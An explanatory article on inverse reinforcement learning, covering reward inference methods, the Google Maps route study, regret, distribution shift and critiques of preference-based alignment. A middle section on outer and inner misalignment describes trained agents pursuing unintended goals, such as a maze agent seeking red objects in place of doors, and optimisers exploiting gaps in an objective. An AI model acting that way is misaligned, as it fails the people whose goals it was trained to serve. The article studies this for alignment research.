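# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions that match human objectives and hold under distribution shift

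## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts with behaviour, such as someone driving to work or stacking a shelf, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

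*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control. In machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) then developed three early algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Part of the motivation was practical. An engineer may know that speed, comfort and distance from the kerb all matter to good driving but not how to weigh them, while a competent driver's behaviour already reflects that weighting.

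Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, have a more demanding use in mind. The true reward, R*, is the reward function that represents what a person wants, and the recovered reward, R-hat, is the one an algorithm outputs. If R-hat came close enough to R*, a machine could optimise it in situations nobody had demonstrated and still do what the person wants. This can fail because R-hat is wrong, or because the system trained on it ends up pursuing something else even though R-hat is fine. The classic methods deal only with recovering the reward.

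### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

Most of the field describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from these parts, which a driver on a road network can illustrate:

- A set of states. For the driver, a state is the road segment the car is on.
- A set of actions, here the turns available at the end of the segment.
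- The dynamics, τ(s′ | s, a), which are the probabilities with which action a in state s leads to each next state s′. On a road map nearly all of them are 0 or 1. For a robot on ice they are not.
- A probability distribution over starting states.
- A reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for each step. A driver's rewards would mostly be negative, since each segment costs time and fuel.
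- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

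G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The agent's objective is the expected return, J(π), which is linear in the reward. If η(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s and moves to s′, then J(π) is the sum of η(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′) over all transitions. The policy and the dynamics determine η, and the reward function only supplies the weights. Several of the methods below depend on this linearity.

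One more quantity comes up constantly. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

where E is the average over next states s′. An action is optimal in a state when no other action there has a higher Q*.

In the inverse problem, R is missing from this list. The algorithm is given the states and actions, usually the dynamics and discount factor, and either the demonstrator's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite batch of trajectories. It must find an R-hat that resembles the reward behind the behaviour. How close the resemblance must be depends on the use. It matters most when the goal is to learn what the demonstrator values. Skalse and Abate point out that when the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator,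 the inferred preferences need not be the real ones, so long as they help the imitation.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying actions

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward function is to copy the demonstrator's actions. Behaviour cloning does this by supervised learning, training a policy to maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. It doesn't need a model of the environment or of what the demonstrator wants.

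The weakness of behavioural cloning is that the policy is trained on states the demonstrator reached but, in use, meets states its own actions lead to. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give the standard result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's states, the best available bound on its expected number of errors over T steps grows with T²ε. This is because one mistake takes the policy to unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to make another. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, so the bound allows a mistake at every step.

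On its own, this is a weak argument for inferring a reward. The same survey gives a bound that grows only with Tε (one error, in the example) for DAgger, a method that still copies actions but asks the demonstrator for the correct action in the states the copy reaches. More contact with the environment and the demonstrator fixes much of the problem without inferring a reward.

The better argument for inferring a reward function is that it remains useful when circumstances change. If a road closes, a table of turns copied from a commuter is no help at the barrier, but a reward function that weighs minutes, tolls and rough surfaces still ranks the remaining routes, and a planner can run again. This is why Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, regarded the reward as the most "transferable" definition of a task. A reward function also needs fewer parameters. *Massively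 Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* observes that a policy covering every possible destination in a network of S states and A actions needs on the order of S²A parameters, while a reward function needs only SA, because a new destination changes the reward at only one place.

This holds only if the recovered weights are close to the commuter's real ones, and a reward function can fit the old routes perfectly even when its weights are not.

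### Three models of the demonstrator

No algorithm can infer a reward function from a demonstrator's actions without an assumption about how those actions depend on the demonstrator's reward. This assumption is called the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate find that most of the literature uses one of three behavioural models.

**Optimality.** The demonstrator takes only optimal actions:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(s, b)

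If several actions tie for best, an optimal demonstrator may mix them in any proportion. If we assume the demonstrator is always optimal, a single mistake rules out every reward function under which that action is suboptimal.

**Boltzmann rationality.** The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours higher-value actions. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows its choices become closer to optimal.

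**Maximum causal entropy.** The demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight on it. Exactly one policy maximises this objective. It has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" Q-function that replaces the maximum in Bellman's recursion with a smoothed version:

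Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b) / α) ]

The two noisy models are similar, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a road with one route home, or right onto a road with two, and all three routes have the same total reward. With α and β set to 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver compares the best route on each side, finds a tie, and turns right half the time. Under maximum causal entropy, all three routes are equally likely, so the driver turns right two thirds of the time. An observer who sees right turns two thirds of the time would conclude from the entropy model that the routes are equally good, and from the Boltzmann model that the right-hand road is better by ln 2, about 0.69. People do not fit any of the three models exactly, and how much that matters is a large, separate question.

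A one-step choice shows how much the assumption contributes to the answer. A demonstrator picks option A over option B 80% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality the odds of A are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The observed odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so

gap = ln 4 / β

The inferred gap is about 1.39 with β = 1 and about 0.69 with β = 2. A strictly optimal demonstrator would mix the options only if they were tied, so under the optimality model the same data give a gap of zero. More observations would not show which figure is right, because the choices depend only on the product of β and the gap. The difference can change which option is better. A penalty of 1 on option A, on the same scale as the reward, would leave A the better option if the gap was 1.39 but make it the worse one if the gap was 0.69.

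### Ng and Russell's linear condition

Ng and Russell asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, these are the functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the short derivation, starting from Bellman's recursion.

Write R as a list of numbers, one per state, and let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions. The value V of following the policy from each state satisfies V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal when, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If P_a is the transition matrix for always taking some other action a, that means P₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives the condition:

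(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a

*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) derives, in matrix form, a similar linear condition for rewards that also depend on the action.

Any reward function R that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, satisfies all of these inequalities, because it makes every behaviour optimal. In general, a great many other rewards satisfy them too, a problem of non-uniqueness that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. To choose among the candidates, they looked for the reward that maximises the difference in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty on the total size of the rewards. The penalty favours simple solutions with few rewarded states. With a cap on how large any reward may be, this becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

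The remedy yields a definite answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the designer. A commuter who barely prefers the motorway to the coast road and one who detests the coast road will both take the motorway if they act optimally, and the method tends to infer a strong dislike of the coast road in both cases.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding the right reward and still obtained a guarantee about behaviour. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R*(s) = w* · φ(s). For a driver, φ might record speed, lane and distance to the next car. Because return is linear in reward, the value of any policy is then w* · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. An algorithm can estimate the demonstrator's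 totals, μ_E, by averaging over the recorded trajectories. It then proceeds in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for w, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

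In each round, the algorithm searches for the reward that most favours the demonstrator over the policies collected so far, then for a policy that does well on that reward. When no reward clearly favours the demonstrator, some mixture of the collected policies has nearly the same feature totals as the demonstrator. If the totals differ by at most ε, then for any w* of length at most 1, the values of the two policies under the true reward also differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng could therefore guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's unknown reward, while conceding that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

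This guarantee is very useful for imitation, but it doesn't ensure that the reward itself is recovered, since a policy can perform well in the demonstrated environment even when the inferred weights are wrong. The guarantee also relies on feature totals that depend on the dynamics, so it no longer holds when the dynamics change. A method that matches a poor demonstrator's totals will also reproduce the demonstrator's shortcomings.

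### The maximum-entropy gradient

Many policies can match a demonstrator's feature totals. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to choose the distribution over trajectories that matches them and is otherwise as random as possible, so as to build in nothing beyond the data. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution gives each trajectory ξ a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

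P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ξ) holds the trajectory's feature counts, θ the weights to learn, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Random dynamics call for the causal-entropy version of the idea described above, in which the demonstrator cannot know in advance how chance will fall.

To fit θ, the algorithm maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of P(ξ) is θ · f(ξ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of its first term is the trajectory's own feature counts, and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature counts under the current model. So the direction of improvement is

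average feature counts in the demonstrations − expected feature counts under the current weights

Each update takes two passes through the environment. A backward pass from the goal computes the soft values, which give the policy for the current weights. A forward pass then follows that policy and counts how often each feature occurs. If the demonstrators used motorways more than the model does, the weight on motorways goes up. When the model's feature counts match the demonstrators', the gradient is zero and learning stops.

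In the 80% example, with a single weight θ on option A, the gradient is 0.8 minus the model's probability of choosing A. At θ = 0 that probability is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.3. The gradient falls to zero at θ = 1.39, the same answer as before for β = 1.

The method extends to neural networks with little change. For each state and action, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* multiplies the same difference of counts by the derivative of the network's reward. Most of the computation is in the two passes, which amount to solving a planning problem at every step of learning.

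### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir suggested in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that an algorithm should not settle on one reward at all. It should begin with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, and revise it by Bayes' rule as actions come in:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here π_R is the Boltzmann policy for the candidate R, and the product runs over all observed state-action pairs. An action that would be a mistake under R makes R less probable but doesn't rule it out.

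The algorithm samples reward functions because it can't enumerate them all. At each step, it slightly changes one value of the current candidate, recomputes Q*, and keeps or discards the change with a probability that depends on how well the new candidate explains the data relative to the old one. After many rounds, each reward function appears in the sample roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Recomputing Q* after every change makes the algorithm slow in large environments.

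The posterior distribution reflects how much data supports an estimate. Suppose that β = 1 and the reward gap in favour of A is either 1.39 or zero, with even prior odds. After 8 choices of A in 10, the larger gap has a posterior probability of about 87%. After 4 in 5, it has about 72%, although the observed frequency is still 80%. The maximum-entropy gradient leads to the same estimate of 1.39 in both cases.

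The all-zero reward no longer fits perfectly here. It implies that the demonstrator acts at random, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against it. Different rewards can still explain the same behaviour equally well, and their relative probability then depends on the prior. A system that must act on the result can use the posterior mean reward. Expected return is linear in reward, so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest expected return averaged over the posterior, provided the environment is the same for all the candidates.

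### Rewards from comparisons

Demonstrations are not the only behaviour that carries information about a reward. People can often say which of two essays is better when they could not write either, and Sun and van der Schaar note that such judgements are also cheaper to collect at scale. The usual behavioural model for them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Given a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

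P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

and the algorithm adjusts r to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, so if people prefer one response 80% of the time, its reward is again 1.39 higher than the other's. The standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, fits such a reward and then trains the language model to score well on it. Sun and van der Schaar class the procedure as inverse reinforcement learning for that reason.

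### Route planning in Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from drivers. Fifteen years later, Google did the same for most of the world's roads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a network of about 200 million states. The demonstrations were about 110 million trips by users, with another 10 million held out for testing. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly.

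In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) reports that the match rate on held-out driving trips worldwide rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. The relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%, though the paper's figures for these come only from its test cities. Barnes adds that users also benefited in live trials but gives no numbers.

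To reduce the computation needed for planning, the engineers used an algorithm that treats the driver's choices as noisy for the next H turns and assumes the driver follows the single best route after that. With H = 1 it reduces to the Bayesian model, and with unlimited H to maximum entropy. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The engineers guess that drivers really do weigh many alternatives nearby and only approximate further ahead. However, the accuracy differences between algorithms were small, often a fraction of a percentage point for the same kind of reward.

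The form of the reward made far more difference. In the test cities, the baseline matched 42.7% of driving trips. A neural network that computed rewards from general road features, such as distance, speed limit and surface, reached 46.3%. A model with a separate adjustable reward for every road segment reached 49.3%, and combining the two reached 50.3%. Much of the gain came from corrections to particular places. In Nottingham, for instance, the map data marked a gated road as private, but drivers used it because the gate almost never closes, so the algorithm raised that segment's reward. This correction helps drivers in Nottingham, but a reward specific to one segment cannot help with roads that nobody has driven yet.

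The test trips came from the same network and fortnight as the training trips, so the headline figures measure prediction under familiar conditions. They also measure agreement with what drivers did, and some drivers were presumably following Google's suggestions, since Google recorded the trips while its navigation was running. The researchers expect that some of the rewards the model learned do not reflect users' real preferences. Google trained a separate reward model for each region. In the one test under changed conditions, the researchers applied these models to other regions, and accuracy dropped.

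## What it means to recover a human's objective

For alignment, a good recovered reward is one that a machine can safely act on, and regret measures how far it falls short. Take an environment M, meaning a Markov decision process without its reward function. Write J*_M(π) for the expected return of policy π in M under the true reward R*. Then

Regret_M(π) = max_π′ J*_M(π′) − J*_M(π)

which is the true reward that someone loses by following π instead of the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning achieves the alignment aim if, in every environment where someone will use R-hat, any policy that scores well on R-hat has low regret.

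The aim gets harder as "every environment" covers a larger set. If the set contains only the environment in which people gave the demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee already comes close to what is needed. R-hat does not have to equal R*, however, since some differences, such as doubling every reward, change nobody's choices.

It also matters that the definition covers any policy that scores well, not only the best one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so a reward function should rank all policies correctly. Suppose R-hat identifies the best route home correctly but scores a minor collision higher than a five-minute delay. A perfect planner would still take the best route, but an imperfect one might choose the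 collision to avoid the delay.

### Four gaps between the person and the machine

A system can fail to do what a person wants in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

R-hat may be wrong even in the situations that people demonstrated. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

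R-hat may also be right in those situations and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the recordings come from a commuter who always drives to work before the schools open. A reward function could be accurate for every road and hour recorded and still lack a penalty for speeding past a school at three in the afternoon, and the data would not reveal the omission.

Optimisation can then steer the machine towards the places where R-hat is wrong. Suppose the true reward is minus the journey time, and R-hat is exact for 999 of 1,000 routes but treats the last, a flooded lane that takes 45 minutes, as if it took 25. The average error is only 0.02 minutes per route. If the best route takes 30 minutes, though, a planner using R-hat will choose the lane every time, and the regret is 15 minutes. The same R-hat would do no harm if it were used only to choose between two ordinary routes. The Future of Life Institute's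 podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* introduces the more general worry that a powerful optimiser will push whatever an incomplete objective leaves out to extreme values.

Finally, R-hat may be right everywhere while the trained policy pursues something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes. Its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent might go to a blue door, or it might very competently go to the red objects, because reaching a door and reaching something red earned the same reward throughout training.

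### Outer and inner misalignment

Errors in the reward are cases of outer misalignment, whether they lie in familiar situations, in new ones, or in places that only an optimiser would look for. A policy that pursues something other than the reward it was trained on is a case of inner misalignment. The total regret splits along the same line. Let π* be the best policy under R*, π̂ the best policy under R-hat, and π the policy that training actually produced. Then

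Regret(π) = [J*(π*) − J*(π̂)] + [J*(π̂) − J*(π)]

The first bracket is the loss from having the wrong reward, and the second is the loss from failing to optimize that reward, which includes both incompetence and inner misalignment. The second bracket can be negative, because if R-hat is bad enough, a policy that only partly optimizes it may serve the person better than one that optimizes it fully.

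A wrong reward and a policy that generalises badly can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm is given demonstrations of people walking to red doors and infers a reward for reaching red things. An agent that optimises this reward will walk to red objects in the new maze, and so will an agent that was trained on a correct reward but learned to seek red objects. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by checking how R-hat, the reward the agent was trained on, scores the bad behaviour. The reward is at fault if the score is high, and the policy is at fault if it is low.

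Inner misalignment can occur only when a system chooses its actions without evaluating the reward. It can therefore occur in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which uses R-hat only during training, but not in a route planner that searches for the best path under R-hat at every request.

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms with a narrower meaning. They applied inner alignment only to a "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. For them, the inner alignment problem is to make that internal objective match the training objective, and the outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what the programmers intend. The broader usage is more practical because it is usually hard to tell whether a network contains such a search, and a policy can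 pursue the wrong goal without one.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's "behavioural objective" as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from watching the system. Any object has a behavioural objective in this sense, even a bottle cap, but the objective may be nothing more than "do what bottle caps do". Likewise, a reward function that fits a person's behaviour perfectly need not describe anything the person is trying to achieve.

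Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the division between inner and outer alignment. According to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he objects to the strategy of capturing what we want very precisely in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. His argument is a good reason not to assume that a safe system needs a perfect reward and a policy perfectly devoted to it. It is a weaker objection to using the two terms for diagnosis, because an engineer whose robot walks to red objects still needs to know whether to fix the reward or the training.

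### Kinds of distribution shift

Whether an error in R-hat matters depends on what changes between learning and use. Several kinds of change go under the name of distribution shift:

- New states. The machine meets situations that no demonstration covered, such as the school at closing time. R-hat has to extrapolate there.
- New dynamics. The states and actions stay the same but the actions have different consequences, as when a road closes or freezes. A reward that mixed up what the driver valued with what used to lead there will now mislead.
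- A different discount factor or horizon. Compare a reward of 10 now with a reward of 15 in five steps. With γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth about 8.9 today, and with γ = 0.99 it is worth about 14.3, so the same reward function supports opposite choices.
- A different demonstrator. The machine may serve someone other than the person it learned from, or it may have learned from a crowd. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet services mostly record short snapshots of many people. When two people act differently in such data, they may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan.
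- The shift that optimisation itself produces. A policy determines which states an agent visits, so any policy that improves on the demonstrator's will visit some states more often than the demonstrator did.

The last kind occurs even if the outside world doesn't change. A designer can partly avoid the others by keeping a system in the city, season and job it learned from. But a machine meant to outperform people has to leave the states where their behaviour provides most of the evidence.

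The machine may also be able to take different actions from the person it learns from. Steinhardt and Evans observe that a software agent would never perform most of the actions people perform in books and videos, and that even within one task, driving in the 1930s is a poor guide to what a self-driving car should do. As with the closed road, this difference is a bigger problem for a machine that copies someone's actions than for one whose reward function captures the reasons behind them.

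### A chess beginner, a smoker and an employee

So far R* has simply been "what the person wants". Behaviour doesn't always settle what that is.

A beginner at chess leaves her queen undefended and loses the game. An algorithm that assumes she plays optimally has to conclude that she likes losing. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but treats them as random, with worse mistakes less likely. Beginners' mistakes are systematic, however, and a player who looks only one move ahead will fall for the same trap every time. An observer who knows she plays this way can infer that she wants to win, and can suggest moves she would welcome but would not have found.

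An observer can infer a chess player's objective from her flawed moves because the observer has a theory of her mistakes, and that theory is easy to check because the rules of chess define winning. Success in a career or in running a city has no such definition. Christiano, an alignment researcher, therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" in inverse reinforcement learning. It determines which parts of a person's behaviour a machine should keep and which it should discard. Without that division, even a perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour would only allow the machine to mimic them.

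A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and say every day that she wants to stop. Her purchases and her statements are both behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates three meanings of "preference": a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. The smoker is disposed to choose cigarettes, may no longer like them much, and judges that she would be better off without them. Each meaning gives a different R*, and more records of her purchases will not show which one a machine should serve.

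Steinhardt and Evans simulated a milder conflict of this sort. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. In one model, she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate costs weigh so heavily that people abandon their earlier plans, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring. Most people would prefer the second model because they already regard procrastination as a mistake. With the smoker, someone has to decide whether the craving or the resolution is the mistake, and that is partly a judgement about what is good for her.

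Employees who follow orders pose a further problem. A reward for stacking boxes would explain a warehouse worker's whole shift, but she may want the wage, her manager's approval, or simply to keep her job. A machine that optimised the inferred reward on her behalf would stack boxes even on her day off, because her stacking reflects her employer's objective more directly than her own.

The wrong objective may even predict a person's actions more accurately than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does something boring for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The hypothesis that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions. The correct hypothesis could in principle predict all of them, but a small flaw in its account of the plan would bring its accuracy below 99%. They acknowledge that finer-grained data should favour the correct hypothesis, because someone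 working towards a goal goes about a boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. But they still have some doubt, because simple models have sometimes predicted better than models that were closer to the underlying mechanism. In language modelling, for example, models that treated a sentence as a chain of words did better than models that gave it the tree structure linguists describe.

### Imitation, narrow tasks and human values

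How much these cases matter depends on what the machine is for. A machine that imitates someone doesn't need a theory of their mistakes, because it can copy them, such as leaving a queen undefended in chess.

Narrow value learning aims for behaviour that people want within a limited domain, and doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. Google's route model is an example, as is most work on inverse reinforcement learning. The machine can outperform its teachers if they can recognise good results that they could not produce themselves. Christiano thinks that goal inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because those decisions affect everything else.

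Ambitious value learning aims to learn what people care about in general. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, so that an AI maximising it can make the world better for people than they could themselves. A utility function here is like a reward function, except that it may depend on the whole history of events. The set of environments over which regret is measured grows to include every situation the AI might face or bring about.

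Shah poses the problem under very generous assumptions. Computing power is unlimited, and researchers can place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of a different life, and watch what they do. He makes these assumptions to set aside practical problems, including distribution shift, which doesn't arise if researchers have already recorded the person's behaviour in every possible situation.

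Even so, the problem remains hard. Christiano considered a similar version wide open and ironically called it the "easy goal inference problem". In this version, an algorithm with unlimited computation receives a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. It has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. The table includes every blunder the chess player would make, but doesn't mark any of them as blunders. Unlimited data would therefore remove errors caused by unfamiliar situations, but not those caused by misreading familiar ones.

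Some readers of Shah's post doubted that people have a single true utility function to find. One pointed out that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so observing someone across many simulated lives would not reveal a consistent utility function. Shah agreed that this objection, if taken seriously, would doom any plan in which an AI maximises a person's true utility function, and suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their memories intact. He also proposed defining the target by ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best one, and choosing a utility function that makes it optimal. Another reader replied that "best" still relies on a standard that nobody can spell out. Shah's construction shows that a suitable utility function exists if the ranking does, but it doesn't help produce the ranking, which is the whole difficulty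 in the smoker's case.

### Preferences that no reward function can express

A reward function may also be the wrong way to represent a human's objective. Standard reward functions are scalar, meaning that each step earns a single number, and Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the current step. Skalse and Abate prove that many sensible preferences do not fit this form. They examine three families of preferences and ask when some reward function ranks all policies in the same order as a given preference does.

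The first family combines several objectives. Suppose a parent wants to make the worse-off of two children as well off as possible. Policy A gives the first child 10 and the second 0, policy B does the reverse, and policy C gives each of them 5. The parent prefers C. A single reward with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two children makes A worth 10w₁, B worth 10w₂, and C worth 5w₁ + 5w₂. C's value is the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can put it above both. Skalse and Abate show that a scalar, Markovian reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this also rules out strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties.

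Attitudes to risk pose a similar problem. Many people would take a certain return of 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this by applying a concave function to the payoff. With a square root, the certain option scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But no reward function yields returns that are the square root of another reward function's returns. When γ is at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Intuitively, a cautious person's willingness to gamble depends on how much they have already gained, and a Markovian reward cannot depend on that.

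The last family, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "always be able to get back to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks policies correctly. In a building where the storeroom door locks from the outside, that function might penalise entering the storeroom. In a second building, where the storeroom has another exit and the cellar door locks instead, the same function would penalise the wrong room. Except in trivial cases, no single reward function works for all environments. This is worse for transfer than an ordinary mistake, because even a perfectly recovered reward for the first building would be wrong in the second.

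Engineers can get around some of this. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function, so the results leave room for imitation. Specialised algorithms exist for each of the three families. Designers can also add the relevant history to the state, or use a utility function over whole histories, but the extra freedom makes inference harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A liking for apples would explain this, but so would a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret a person would suffer from the best scalar approximation to that person's preferences, and the practical importance of the results depends heavily on the answer.

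### The case against matching preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the Markovian form and to a broader approach they see in alignment research, which treats human values as preferences, models people as roughly maximising those preferences, and gives AI systems the task of satisfying them. Inverse reinforcement learning is one of their main examples.

Some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' criticisms concern what a reward function can represent. The wish to keep a promise depends on having made it, so a reward function can represent that wish only if the state description records promises. A harder problem is that some preferences are incomplete. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may find neither option better, yet not consider them equally good. If the two were exactly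 equal, a small bonus on one side would decide the matter, and often it doesn't. Any reward function assigns a number to each option, so it must rank one above the other or rank them equally. Utility functions over whole histories have the same problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, health or helpfulness. A bare ranking of options omits the reasons, which matter under distribution shift. Suppose two people prefer a blunt doctor to a tactful one, the first because she values honesty and the second because he is in a hurry. Their choices will diverge when the more honest doctor takes longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling decisions in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several distinct standards,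 weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then decides.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions have the advantage of being compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures could express any preferences, including incomplete ones, but it would be impossibly long and would offer little guidance in situations it didn't cover. Every representation has to trade expressiveness against structure and ease of computation. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as when a driver weighs minutes against tolls. A machine that has to act must do something even when its user's preferences don't settle the choice, although a system that can represent this gap could at least ask the user first.

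For broader systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preferences as the target. They propose that an AI system follow the standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. This would handle the smoker better than a reward inferred from her purchases, since a good assistant would not order her cigarettes merely because she usually buys them. The machine would still have to infer what a good assistant does, and if it learns this from examples and judgements, it can misread them or extend them badly to cases nobody considered.

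## What behaviour in one environment leaves open about the reward

Many reward functions lead to identical behaviour, so the algorithm can't single out R* even with unlimited demonstrations, the right dynamics and discount factor, and a demonstrator who fits the assumed behavioural model exactly. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where people gave the demonstrations, but much of what is harmless there becomes harmful when the environment changes.

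### Changes to a reward that change no decision

The simplest harmless change to a reward function is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies every policy's expected return by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

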